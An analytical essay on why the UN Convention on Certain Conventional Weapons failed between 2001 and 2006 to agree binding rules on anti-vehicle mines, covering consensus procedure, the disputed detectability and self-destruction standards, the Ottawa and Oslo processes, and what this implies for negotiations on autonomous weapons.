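# The failed UN talks on anti-vehicle mines as a precedent for autonomous weapons law

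## The convention, its consensus practice and the gap on anti-vehicle mines, 1980 to 2001

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons for humanitarian reasons. Its parties decide by consensus, and in November 2006 they ended five years of talks on anti-vehicle mines without agreeing on binding rules because a minority objected. Some campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention) now cite this failure as evidence that the CCW cannot produce binding law on those weapons either. For example, Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, named both subjects among those that the CCW's annual meeting had failed to advance, and blamed Russia alone.

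### The structure of the convention

The CCW grew out of expert meetings that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convened in the 1970s. States negotiated it under United Nations auspices in 1979 and 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. The main text is a framework, with articles on scope, membership and amendment. The rules on weapons sit in separate protocols:

| Protocol | Subject | Adopted | In force |
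|---|---|---|---|
| I | Weapons that injure by fragments X-rays cannot detect | 1980 | 1983 |
| II | Mines, booby-traps and other devices | 1980, amended 1996 | 1983, amended version 1998 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | 1983 |
| IV | Blinding laser weapons | 1995 | 1998 |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | 2006 |

A state that joins the convention has to accept at least two of its protocols, under the treaty text in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). It chooses which two and can add others at any time, so membership varies by protocol. In January 2021, the convention had 125 parties, Protocol I had 118 and Protocol V had only 96, according to *Majorities, Not Consensus* by the political scientist Rosert (2021).

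A government that dislikes a new protocol can stay out of it and never be bound by it. Objecting to its adoption is therefore a rather odd step, because it stops the other states from having the protocol, at least inside the CCW.

### Consensus, voting and Article 8

Consensus means adopting a decision without a vote when no state objects. A 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defines it as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". How much of this practice is law and how much is habit matters for any argument based on the mine talks. Boese's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters* (*Arms Control Today*, 2005) reported that parties could force a vote but that "the practice is discouraged". The documents support a weaker claim than Boese's.

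Article 8 of the convention governs new protocols. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Any party may at any time propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover.
2. The UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, notifies all parties and asks whether they want a conference.
3. If a majority agrees, and that majority numbers at least eighteen parties, the Secretary-General must promptly convene a conference and invite all states, including those outside the convention.
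4. The conference "may agree", with the full participation of every state represented, on protocols "which shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention".
5. An adopted protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it.

The majority in step 3 is only for holding a meeting. The floor of eighteen mattered somewhat at the start, since the convention needed only twenty members to enter into force, but by December 2001 it had 88 members and a majority meant 45. Step 4 contains no number and refers back to 1980, when the delegates adopted the convention without a vote. Article 8 also provides for Review Conferences, which can consider new protocols too, but the wording on adoption there is identical. The text therefore leaves open whether a majority can adopt anything.

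According to Rosert, the delegates did not vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. This weakens the literal reading of "the same manner", which would seem to require consensus. Rosert also reports that in 1995 the UN Office of Legal Affairs concluded that a procedure resulting from such a failure to decide creates no rule for later conferences, and that a conference may choose a different one.

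The rules of procedure do not settle how many parties must agree to a decision. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) requires the conference to take decisions "in accordance with Article 8" of the 1980 convention. Rosert argues that a majority could change the voting procedure, relying on Rule 18, under which a majority of the participating parties forms a quorum. That inference looks doubtful, because a quorum fixes how many delegations must be present, not how many must agree. Rule 51 allows the conference to amend its rules by "a decision of the Conference" but, like Rule 34, sets no threshold.

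When the Second Review Conference opened in December 2001, its president made a formal statement about Rule 34, recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001). He said that the parties had always "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". The statement does not forbid voting, but it means that the "practice" of voting Boese describes did not exist. A state that wanted a vote in 2005 could cite a respectable legal opinion but no precedent. It would first have had to win a dispute over whether voting was allowed, among delegations used to settling such disputes by consensus. Procedural disputes alone can keep a meeting from proceeding formally. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted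 the participation of observers, and the annual meeting had to proceed informally.

Consensus had not prevented binding law before 2001, though. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) shows that the First Review Conference adopted both the blinding-laser protocol and the amended mines protocol by consensus. The later talks on anti-vehicle mines used the same decision procedure, so an explanation of their failure has to include why states objected.

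### How anti-vehicle mines work and whom they harm

A person sets off an anti-personnel mine by touching or approaching it. Anti-vehicle mines are meant for use against tanks, armoured carriers and trucks. The amended mines protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" for a person to set off, but it does not define anti-vehicle mines. Diplomats call them "mines other than anti-personnel mines", or MOTAPM.

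Two UN offices and a Geneva demining centre held a meeting on anti-vehicle mines in November 2015. UNODA, UNMAS and GICHD's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2015) provides much of the practical detail here, including a typical weight of 5 to 10 kilograms and the size of a dinner plate. Blast mines work by explosive force alone, and most mine bodies are now plastic, which makes them hard to find with a metal detector. Shaped-charge mines focus the explosion to pierce armour and contain more metal. Armies lay both kinds mainly in defence, to block or divert an advancing column. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tampers with it.

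A bus can set off an anti-vehicle mine much as a military truck can. In South Sudan, a commercial bus travelling between towns hit one, and the explosion killed six people and wounded ten. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge had mined rural roads and forest tracks. Anti-vehicle mines caused more than 57 percent of landmine casualties there from 2010 to 2014, as farmers brought ploughs and harvesters onto long-unused land. Researchers counted 137 incidents worldwide in the first nine months of 2015, with 232 people killed and 259 injured. Civilians made up 54 percent of the casualties.

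A very small number of mines can stop traffic and farming over a wide area, because nobody knows where they are. On roads in Angola, the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, found on average one anti-vehicle mine every 26 kilometres, and near Herat in Afghanistan it found one for every 50,000 square metres it cleared. Clearing such ground also takes much longer than clearing a dense, regular minefield. In Somaliland, 162 of the 180 hazardous areas still on HALO's list were roads, and many of the mines on them contained very little metal. HALO estimated that if the mines had been metal-cased, the territory could have been clear by 2012, saving donors about 30 million dollars.

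These figures date from well after the talks, and delegates in 2001 had thinner evidence. Kaye and Solomon (2002), in *The Second Review Conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, quote an ICRC survey that found 20 anti-vehicle mine incidents in Red Cross and Red Crescent operations in 11 countries during the 1990s. The incidents killed 16 staff and injured 63. Each one led to the cancellation of relief to people already in need, and where mined roads forced the ICRC to deliver by air, its costs rose between 10 and 20 times. Twenty incidents in a decade is a small count, even for one family of organisations. The case for new rules relied heavily on journeys that people did not make and food that did not arrive, which are harder to count than casualties and easier for a sceptical government to dismiss.

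### What the rules of 1996 left out

Amended Protocol II, as states call the mines protocol in its 1996 form, does apply to anti-vehicle mines. A party that lays them has to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, record their location, and clear or maintain the minefield once active hostilities end. It may not use them indiscriminately, and it may not use a mine that common mine detectors set off. But the technical requirements, which Matheson, in *Filling the Gaps in the Conventional Weapons Convention*, called "the heart of the protections for civilians", are far stricter for anti-personnel mines:

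| Subject | Anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Common detectors must register a signal equal to 8 grams of iron | No requirement |
| Active life of mines laid by hand | Self-destruction and self-deactivation, unless the mines lie in a monitored, perimeter-marked area | No requirement |
| Active life of mines delivered by aircraft or artillery | Self-destruction and self-deactivation, with no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days | Self-destruction or self-neutralization, plus back-up self-deactivation, "to the extent feasible" |

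A mine self-deactivates when a part it cannot work without, such as a battery, runs out permanently. The phrase "to the extent feasible" greatly weakens the only technical rule on anti-vehicle mines, because a party with old stocks can argue that fitting them with new fuzes is not feasible.

Human Rights Watch's *Low Metal Content Antivehicle Mines* (2001) recalls that the parties considered a proposal to apply the 8-gram standard to mines in general during the review of 1995 and 1996. They accepted it for anti-personnel mines but failed to reach consensus on anti-vehicle mines. Participants at the 2015 meeting heard a milder but compatible explanation for the gap, that negotiators had put most of their effort into the anti-personnel mines that were then killing so many civilians.

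Matheson's article, which argues for the American proposals of 2001, helps explain why the same states could accept limits on anti-personnel mines but resist limits on anti-vehicle mines. Russia and China held very large stocks of anti-personnel mines that broke the new standards, and were hard to persuade. They eventually judged the limits militarily acceptable and the cost of conversion reasonable, given the benefit to civilians and the "political penalty" for refusing. Anti-vehicle mines were less dangerous to people on foot, and armed forces valued them more. The penalty for refusing limits on them was presumably lower too, because the public campaign of the 1990s was about anti-personnel mines.

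### Why the Mine Ban Treaty did not close the gap

That campaign wanted a ban, which Amended Protocol II did not provide. In October 1996, five months after the protocol's adoption, 75 governments that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, where the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This became known as the Ottawa Process, and it ran outside the CCW and the UN. According to Human Rights Watch, a state could take full part in the final negotiations only if it had first signed a declaration committing it to the goal of a ban treaty. The rules allowed decisions on substance by a two-thirds vote, though nobody called one. Negotiators adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and 121 states signed it that December.

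The treaty prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines because governments had to accept the process's single aim before they could negotiate, and that aim concerned only anti-personnel mines. Some states and campaign groups hold that the ban extends to any mine a person can set off, including anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuzes, while others, Kaye and Solomon note, confine it to mines designed to be set off by a person.

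The governments whose minefields mattered most had also not joined the treaty. In November 2001 Matheson thought it unlikely that the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan would join in the foreseeable future. All five were parties to the CCW, so anyone who wanted them to accept limits on anti-vehicle mines had a strong reason to go back to that consensus forum.

### The American and Danish proposal

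Disarmament Diplomacy's *CCW PrepCom* (2001) traces the proposal for a protocol on anti-vehicle mines to the United States and Denmark in 1995. This fits Matheson's recollection that the First Review Conference debated limits on these mines and then deferred them. The United States tried again in December 1999, at the first annual conference of the parties to Amended Protocol II. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Wants Strengthened CCW Landmines Protocol*, it asked them to extend the detectability and self-destruction requirements to anti-vehicle mines, and to tighten the failure standard for remotely delivered mines from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The other delegations showed little reaction. Boese dates the effort to 2001, when the United States and Denmark proposed a protocol.

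In December 2000 the United States proposed its ideas as changes to the technical annex of the existing protocol. According to Kaye and Solomon, states that used mines objected to the stricter failure standard itself. Some members of the Mine Ban Treaty, including Norway, objected to any improvement in the rules for anti-personnel mines, because improving the rules seemed to imply that such mines were legitimate.

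On 4 April 2001 the United States and Denmark proposed a separate protocol on anti-vehicle mines alone, which avoided that second dispute. The proposal still faced a legal objection, because Article 8 allows new protocols on weapons "not covered" by existing ones, and Amended Protocol II already covered these mines to some degree. Most delegations accepted the reply that "covered" meant comprehensively governed.

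The plan was modest: all anti-vehicle mines would have to be detectable with commonly available equipment, and all those delivered by aircraft or artillery would have to self-destruct, with self-deactivation as a back-up. Edward Cummings, the head of the American delegation, presented it as setting no limit on how long mines laid by hand could stay active. The plan would also do little to hurt American forces, because the American military believed that detectable, self-destructing mines could stop armour well enough and regarded other mines as a danger to its own troops. The burden would fall on countries with large stocks of older mines. Only Mexico wanted to ban anti-vehicle mines outright, and it never formally submitted the idea.

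By December 2001 the proposal had twelve sponsors, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Second Review Conference did not adopt it. Instead, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a working body open to all of them. Its mandate was to "further explore" the issue and submit a report "adopted by consensus", which made consensus a written requirement, at least for the report.

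## The negotiations of 2001 to 2006 and why they failed

The Group of Governmental Experts spent its first year, 2002, on papers about the problem. The United Nations' *Report of the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006) lists papers by the ICRC and the UN's mine-clearance service on the effects on civilians and relief work, by Germany and Romania on sensitive fuzes, and by the United States on the engineering of detectability and self-destruction. It also lists a Russian paper on restricting the use of the mines and a Chinese one on their technical aspects. In December 2002 the parties gave anti-vehicle mines and explosive remnants of war (unexploded and abandoned munitions) separate working groups and mandates, according to the Acronym Institute's *Third Meeting of CCW States Parties, Geneva, December 12-13*.

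Denmark, the United States and other states submitted a complete draft protocol at the group's sixth session. Russia also took an active part in the talks, submitting six papers at that session on subjects from detectability to explosions under aid vehicles.

Between 2001 and 2005, the sponsors' plan came to cover mines laid by hand, which the original American plan had left free of any time limit, and the number of sponsors grew from twelve to about thirty. Boese reported that the sponsors also dropped their demand for a complete ban on undetectable anti-vehicle mines and now allowed them inside perimeter-marked areas.

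### The two disputed rules

Ambassador Markku Reimaa of Finland coordinated the mine talks in 2005 and turned the proposals into a set of recommendations, much of which was fairly uncontroversial. The dispute was over detectability and active life. This report's wording on those two issues comes from the versions his successor circulated in 2006.

To count as detectable under the proposals, a laid mine had to return a signal at least as strong as that of a single 8-gram lump of iron buried 5 centimetres deep, and commonly available equipment had to be able to pick it up. Amended Protocol II had already set the same standard for anti-personnel mines. One version of the proposals would also have let states approve other detection methods by a four-fifths majority of those present and voting, which was unusual in a forum that had never voted.

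The rule on active life has two limits. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct or self-neutralize within 45 days of arming, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. (Self-neutralization makes the mine inoperable without blowing it up.) For 1,000 mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, this means:

| Time after arming | Mines that may still work | What must have happened |
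|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1,000 | The mines arm |
| Day 45 | 100 | The first mechanism has destroyed or neutralized at least 900 |
| Day 120 | 1 | The back-up has disabled at least 99 of the remaining 100 |

So if the first mechanism only just passes, the back-up has to work in 99 of every 100 mines in which the first failed. In general, if *p* is the share of mines in which the first mechanism fails and *q* is the share of those in which the back-up also fails, the rule requires *p* × *q* ≤ 0.001. The more reliable the first mechanism is, the less reliable the back-up has to be. If the first fails in only 2 percent of mines, that leaves 20 of every 1,000, and the back-up may fail in one of those 20, or 5 percent.

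A 99 percent success rate is easier to meet than it sounds for an electronic mine, because its fuze stops working when the battery runs out. Purely mechanical mines have no battery, so a state with large stocks of them would presumably have had to refit or replace them.

A voluntary annex set a 90 percent confidence level for proving that mines met the first reliability limit. A state could reach that level by testing 22 mines without a failure. The annex set no confidence level for the second limit, where reaching 90 percent would have taken about 2,300 tests without a failure.

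Neutralized and deactivated mines also stay in the ground with their explosive inside. If all 1,000 mines complied by neutralizing themselves, a farmer still could not tell that the field was safe. The detectability rule therefore matters even for mines that stop working on time.

Both rules exempted perimeter-marked areas, which the draft defined as areas monitored by soldiers or other authorised people, or protected by fencing "or other means", to keep civilians out. The reasoning was that a lasting, undetectable mine does little harm if civilians cannot reach it. The exemption would have suited a state with a permanent minefield along its border. Its weakness was that it relied on someone maintaining the fence or the patrol, and during active hostilities the draft called for warning signs only "to the extent feasible".

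The exemption also caused a dispute over trade. Some delegations wanted to ban transfers of long-lasting, undetectable mines, while others asked why a state should be unable to buy a mine it could lawfully use inside a fenced area.

### The refusal of a negotiating mandate in November 2005

The group's mandate for 2005, reproduced in UN Geneva's *Group of Governmental Experts of States Parties to CCW to Meet* (2005), was to consider all proposals "with the aim of elaborating appropriate recommendations". This did not authorise the group to negotiate a treaty. The sponsors wanted the annual meeting on 24 and 25 November 2005 to authorise negotiations based on Reimaa's text.

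Russia and China led several countries in refusing. The Chinese ambassador, Hu Xiaodi, spoke of a "wide divergence on many basic elements", and Anatoly Antonov, the head of the Russian delegation, said that the parties were "merely on the threshold" of understanding what the proposed arrangements would imply. Jeffrey Kovar, speaking for the United States, replied that the views were not that far apart on substance. An American official told Boese that the issue came down to "political will". Brazil and Pakistan also had concerns, but U.S. officials did not expect any other country to block an agreement that Russia and China supported.

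The complaint that a decision was premature had some merit. Reimaa's final version was dated 22 November, two days before the annual meeting, and the Brazilian general who chaired the military experts in 2006 later wrote that the group had not thoroughly discussed this version. But the arguments over detectability and active life were four years old by then, and another week with the text seems unlikely to have changed how anyone would have voted.

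The parties renewed the old mandate almost word for word, with recommendations now due at the Third Review Conference. Kovar said that the United States was "not interested in continuous study", though it would not block further work. Human Rights Watch (2005) warned the meeting that renewed talks could easily make "an already weak text" even weaker, and argued that "no protocol is better than a fatally flawed protocol". It also credited the discussions with helping to change many states' practices, and asked the parties to turn their attention to cluster munitions.

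### The three compromises of 2006

Carlos Antonio da Rocha Paranhos of Brazil took over as coordinator in 2006. He circulated a questionnaire, and he and the military experts held 36 informal meetings over three sessions. Before the last session he produced a "Set of Provisions", which the subtitle described as a compilation of provisions that "could command consensus". It covered definitions, recording, clearance, transfers and assistance. In the final version, the articles on detectability and active life contained only headings and footnotes, which referred to an appendix with three options.

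| Option | Effect on a state that joined the protocol | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Both rules apply, but a state may defer compliance for up to 12 years | Russia, Pakistan and Cuba; China had objected to the cost and difficulty |
| Optional binding annexes | Each rule binds only the states that declare that they accept it | New Zealand, India and Japan; Germany and Switzerland wanted binding rules |
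| Best practice | Both rules are voluntary | Germany, Switzerland, Norway, Japan and others that wanted binding rules |

The first option was less strict than its name suggests. It required a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism with a back-up, but the 10 percent and one-in-1,000 limits were in the voluntary annex, and each state would assess the reliability of its own mines. The second option put the limits in binding text, so a state that accepted the optional annex on active life would have taken on a more exact obligation than any state under the first option.

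The United States preferred Reimaa's text or the sponsors' draft but backed the optional annexes. Its delegate, Ronald Bettauer, argued in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007) that the annexes fitted the design of the CCW, whose members already choose their protocols. Governments that could not accept the two limits could still sign up to the rest. South Korea was ready to consider this approach.

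The objections came largely from governments that wanted a stronger text. New Zealand feared that optional rules on the central points would undermine humanitarian law, and India did not want parties to be able to opt out. Japan wanted the same obligations for everyone, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 2nd Meeting* (2006). Mexico, which would have preferred a total ban, could not join a consensus on any text that failed to strengthen Amended Protocol II. With the two rules made optional or voluntary, the rest of the text mostly restated duties that the members of that protocol already had and added some controls on transfers.

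Russia's position on the optional annexes is less clear. Antonov said that all technical parameters should be "for optional application", which could describe either the second or the third option. Even if Russia and China had agreed to the annexes, the states that wanted equal obligations would have had to compromise too. Russia and China's resistance to binding rules made the weaker options necessary, but their opposition alone does not explain why the talks failed.

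The Third Review Conference met from 7 to 17 November 2006. Canada called the situation an impasse on the first day, and the United States said it was time to finish the work or give up. Instead, as Reaching Critical Will reported, the parties agreed to "discuss further feasible precautions" to protect civilians, and set aside two days for mines at their 2007 meeting.

### What the objectors argued

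Antonov made the fullest case against binding rules on the opening day. Russia relied heavily on anti-vehicle mines for its defence, and he said that nobody had yet shown that they posed a real danger to civilians. Australia called the evidence "irrefutable" at the same meeting. Antonov's claim is hard to accept as stated, because the ICRC had documented deaths among its own staff and the UN had submitted field reports from Afghanistan and Angola. He could have argued more plausibly that nobody had reliable totals.

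Antonov's argument about detection was better. Armies lay mines so that the enemy will not find them, but civilians need them found after the war, so he proposed improving detectors instead of redesigning mines. This would move the cost from the army that lays the mine to whoever has to clear it, often a poor country or a charity. Antonov also doubted that a single limit on active life could suit every military situation, and he warned that advanced mines would make developing countries dependent on producers in richer ones. Cuba made a similar point about technology and added that it lived under threat of American attack. The leading sponsor's own forces stood to lose little from the rules, which probably hurt the proposal.

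China's objection was more practical. It argued in 2005 that detectable, self-destructing mines were too difficult and expensive to make, and in 2006 it asked for a solution that took account of countries' different economic and technological capabilities. China had submitted its own "package solution" in 2005 and said it wanted to keep negotiating a balanced text. The offer of 12 years to meet the standards for anti-vehicle mines was a reasonable answer to an objection about cost. It was longer than the period of up to nine years that Amended Protocol II had allowed for anti-personnel mines, when six states had declared that they would defer compliance.

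Delaying compliance by 12 years would not have satisfied Pakistan, which regarded undetectable, long-lasting mines as critically important to the defence of certain countries. Its delegate, Khan, rejected the idea that a few reluctant states had prevented agreement. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008), he said that "the ingredients for consensus were not there", because the proposals did not balance security and humanitarian concerns. He added that, in Pakistan's experience, humanitarian demining did not require mines to be detectable or to disable themselves. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining had told the same conference the opposite and asked for the 8-gram standard.

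Khan's diagnosis and the American one are more similar than they look. If the obstacle was political will, then some governments understood the proposals and did not want them, which is roughly what Khan said about Pakistan. Washington's mistake was to treat the remaining gap as small. Five years of papers and dozens of private meetings had settled many clauses, but the parties ended with three incompatible texts on the two clauses that would have changed which mines an army could use.

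### Why Protocol V succeeded

During these years, the same states, working by consensus in the same expert group, did agree on a binding protocol on explosive remnants of war. They adopted it as Protocol V on 28 November 2003, less than a year after the subject got its own working group. It entered into force on 12 November 2006, in the middle of the conference where they failed to agree on anti-vehicle mines.

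The difference is mostly that Protocol V does not require any state to give up a particular weapon or rebuild its stocks to a numerical standard. According to UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration* (2006), it provides for "post-conflict remedial measures of a generic nature", together with generic preventive measures to make munitions more reliable. States are encouraged, but not required, to take the preventive measures. In practice the remedies are clearance, exchange of information and assistance to affected countries. India valued the protocol's recognition of a right to seek and receive help.

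Before the Second Review Conference, Switzerland had proposed a more demanding plan, with rules specifically on submunitions, the bomblets that cluster munitions release. The plan included technical improvements to reduce the number of duds, controls on transfers and the destruction of unreliable stocks. It was much like the proposal on anti-vehicle mines, and it also failed. The Swiss delegate recalled in 2006 that the parties had preferred to concentrate on post-conflict remedies for all unexploded munitions.

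Russia's statements fit this explanation. Antonov praised Protocol V as an example of balanced interests and compromise, and in the same speech refused to accept restrictions on specific munitions without evidence that they were especially dangerous. Both Russia's and the United States' willingness to accept design standards depended on the weapon. The United States was the chief advocate of technical limits on anti-vehicle mines, but it held that existing law was adequate for explosive remnants and should come before any new rules on cluster munitions.

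The mine negotiators could have come close to copying the formula by adopting Paranhos's text without the two disputed articles, since it had provisions on recording, clearance and assistance. But general duties were an advance for explosive remnants because these had no CCW protocol of their own before 2003. Anti-vehicle mines already had such duties under Amended Protocol II, and the only large gap left concerned their design.

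Some governments that agreed to Protocol V did not join it at once. By the end of the 2006 conference, 27 states had consented to be bound, including India. The United States, Russia and China had not, though all three had said a year earlier that they were moving towards ratification.

### The national declarations of November 2006

On 16 November 2006, with no prospect of a protocol, Denmark, the United States and nine other states presented a joint declaration. Under the text in the United Nations' *Declaración sobre las minas antivehículo* (2006), each government intended to adopt the following as national policy:

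- It would use no undetectable anti-vehicle mine outside a perimeter-marked area, with detectability defined by the 8-gram standard.
- Outside such areas it would use only mines that met both limits on active life, at 45 and 120 days.
- It would prevent transfers to anyone other than an authorised state body, and to any state that had not declared the same policy. Transfers would need an end-user certificate, and mines that fell short of the standards could change hands only for destruction or for work and training in mine clearance.

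Speakers on the last day gave the number of supporters as about 20, 21 or 23. The United Nations' *Declaration on Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2007), a later amendment included among the conference papers in the UN final document, names 25 states, including Australia, Canada, France, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Germany presented its own declaration. Russia, China, Pakistan and Cuba are not on the list, and neither is Finland, whose ambassador had drafted the recommendations. India did not join either, but said that its practice was consistent with the recommendations.

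The signatories made it their policy to follow the numerical limits that the binding option of 2006 had left voluntary. However, a declaration of intent is much easier to abandon than a treaty, and this one placed no new obligations on the states that had resisted the limits. The signatories also said they would resume work on a protocol if circumstances changed and consensus proved possible. The United States went further and told the conference it would keep pressing for negotiations inside the CCW.

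## After 2006, when the mine issue stalled and cluster munitions left the forum

The attempt to write a protocol on anti-vehicle mines failed in November 2006, but the issue stayed in the CCW. On the last day of the Third Review Conference, its president, Ambassador Rivasseau of France, said that the issue would remain on the agenda for further discussion, according to the United Nations record of the closing session. Governments were still asking for work on it in 2026, but most of them wanted little more than regular discussion, rather than the binding protocol they had sought in 2006.

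Fihn and Harrison (2006), two observers from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), describe in *WILPF report from the 2006 Review Conference* how Germany urged the parties to "seize the moment" and negotiate on mines. The United States, the chief sponsor of the mine proposal, replied that without consensus there was no point in even discussing mines further. Russia, the chief opponent, quickly agreed, though for more or less opposite reasons. The parties scheduled more discussion for 2007 anyway. According to UNODA, UNMAS and GICHD, attention to mines then faded until 2011 as governments turned to cluster munitions.

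### Norway's announcement and the treaty of 2008

Cluster munitions scatter submunitions, many of which fail to explode and then endanger civilians much as mines do. In 2006 Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed that the CCW negotiate rules on cluster munitions, and 27 countries came to support the proposal. The United Kingdom suggested a much weaker step, a single expert meeting on how existing law applied. The United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and Australia preferred the British text. Mexico called it inadequate, but the parties adopted it because nobody would block it.

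Norway then announced that it would host a conference in Oslo to start work on a ban outside the CCW. Few governments welcomed this. The United States said that separate meetings would not produce widely applicable rules, and Australia argued that any treaty had to include the major producers and users. Ireland, which had co-sponsored the stronger proposal, said it would keep working within the CCW. Paranhos, the Brazilian ambassador who had just spent a year seeking agreement on mines without success, urged delegations to stay with the convention and its consensus practice.

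Campaigners were much keener. Hannon, speaking for Mines Action Canada, cited the mine talks and said there was "every reason to suppose" that the CCW's discussions on cluster munitions would go the same way, and that the next Review Conference would not adopt a protocol. This was an early use of the mine talks as a precedent, and it came within minutes of the delegations' closing speeches about them.

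The Oslo Process produced its treaty on 30 May 2008, about eighteen months after Norway's announcement. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch, writing in Just Security (2023), attributes its success to four features:

- Participants had to accept the goal of a ban before they could negotiate.
- They agreed early on a deadline of less than two years.
- The rules allowed votes, though nobody called one.
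- Campaigners and survivors took part alongside governments.

Docherty offers this as a model for autonomous weapons. The Ottawa Process on anti-personnel mines had also started from an agreed aim and allowed voting, so Norway was following a tested method.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. Docherty reports that its parties had destroyed 99 percent of their stocks by 2022, or 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 178 million submunitions. Membership has since levelled off. The convention had 111 parties in May 2023, and its *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026) gives the number as 112. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined, and the latter two have both used cluster munitions since Russia's full-scale invasion. Australia's warning about the major users was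 therefore right about who would stay out, but it was a weaker argument for staying in the CCW, which did not bind those states either.

### Who blocked the cluster munitions protocol of 2011

After 2006 the CCW's expert group carried on with cluster munitions and produced a draft Protocol VI, which the Fourth Review Conference considered in November 2011. Hertwig (2012), in *UN-Waffenübereinkommen*, compares the draft with the treaty that was already in force:

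| Subject | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Draft CCW protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | All cluster munitions covered by the treaty | Only some categories |
| Transition period | None | Eight years, extendable by four, for munitions made after 1980 with at least one safeguard mechanism |
| Destruction of banned stocks | Within eight years | No deadline |

The United States campaigned for the draft, which would have let it keep using some types of cluster munition and destroy the banned types on its own schedule. Most of the states that had joined the Oslo treaty opposed the draft, and under the consensus practice their opposition was enough to block it. Hertwig does not single out any government, but 68 states had ratified the treaty by March 2012, so the opposition was broad, whereas only a few states had refused binding rules on mines. The opponents objected that the CCW would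 adopt a much lower standard on a subject that humanitarian law already covered, which Hertwig says had never happened before.

So Hannon was right about the outcome, but the comparison with the mine talks only partly fits. Binding mine rules failed because states that relied on the weapon refused them. In 2011, one of the largest owners of cluster munitions wanted the binding text, and states that had renounced them turned it down. This had happened to some extent in 2006 too, when Germany, Norway and others rejected the weaker options on mines. But those governments had no better treaty to fall back on, while the Oslo states did and so lost little by refusing.

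This makes the 2011 talks poor evidence of what the CCW would have done if Norway had stayed. The Oslo treaty gave dozens of governments a reason to reject a compromise. It may also have encouraged the United States to seek one, since the American delegation had opened the 2006 conference by saying that it saw no reason to work on cluster munitions. Because the draft was rejected, countries with large stockpiles outside the Oslo treaty remained free to use even the categories it would have banned.

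### The return of the mine issue in 2011 and 2012

At the same Review Conference, Germany tried to revive work on anti-vehicle mines, with support from Argentina, Australia, Ireland, Poland and Switzerland. The six asked for an expert group to examine how states applied humanitarian law to these mines and to draw up recommendations. Hertwig lists Belarus, China, Cuba, Pakistan and Russia as the main opponents of the 2006 protocol. None of them stopped the new request, perhaps because it involved no negotiation. The parties agreed to hold a three-day meeting of experts in April 2012, which would report to their annual meeting that November.

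Hertwig called this a small success and said the April meeting would show how serious states were about new negotiations. In November 2012, the parties "welcomed" the experts' report but failed to agree on any further work. The account by UNODA, UNMAS and GICHD does not identify the states that refused. For a few years afterwards, the annual agenda mentioned anti-vehicle mines only as an example under "other issues", where governments could report on their national policies.

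### Whether better evidence of harm made a difference

In 2006 Russia and Pakistan had questioned the evidence that anti-vehicle mines harmed civilians. According to Fihn and Harrison, a Pakistani paper claimed that "no credible statistics exist" and that the few known incidents came from civil wars involving armed groups. Nobody was counting casualties systematically, but there was already more evidence than the paper suggested. Reaching Critical Will's *Landmines* cites a UN finding that in 2003 just 16 anti-vehicle mines had affected aid deliveries to almost 300,000 people in Angola. It also cites a 2006 report by the charity Landmine Action that identified 56 affected countries.

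To fill that gap, the Geneva demining centre and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a study of the mines' effects on aid and development in 2014, and began recording incidents worldwide in 2015. The researchers combined reports from governments, national mine-clearance authorities and the media. They counted 137 incidents in the first nine months of 2015, in which 491 people were killed or injured. That is between three and four casualties per incident, because vehicles carry several people. Syria, Mali, Ukraine, Cambodia, Afghanistan and Yemen accounted for 88 of the incidents.

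The researchers expected the true figures to be higher, because many accident reports did not record the type of mine. In South Sudan the number of victims was fairly low because insecurity kept people from travelling, and the UN's clearance staff expected it to rise once peace returned. Afghanistan's representative said that mined roads and farmland were preventing displaced people from going home and affecting many planned development projects. In Libya, armed groups had looted government stores of anti-vehicle mines, and the concern was that they could turn the mines into improvised bombs or move them across borders.

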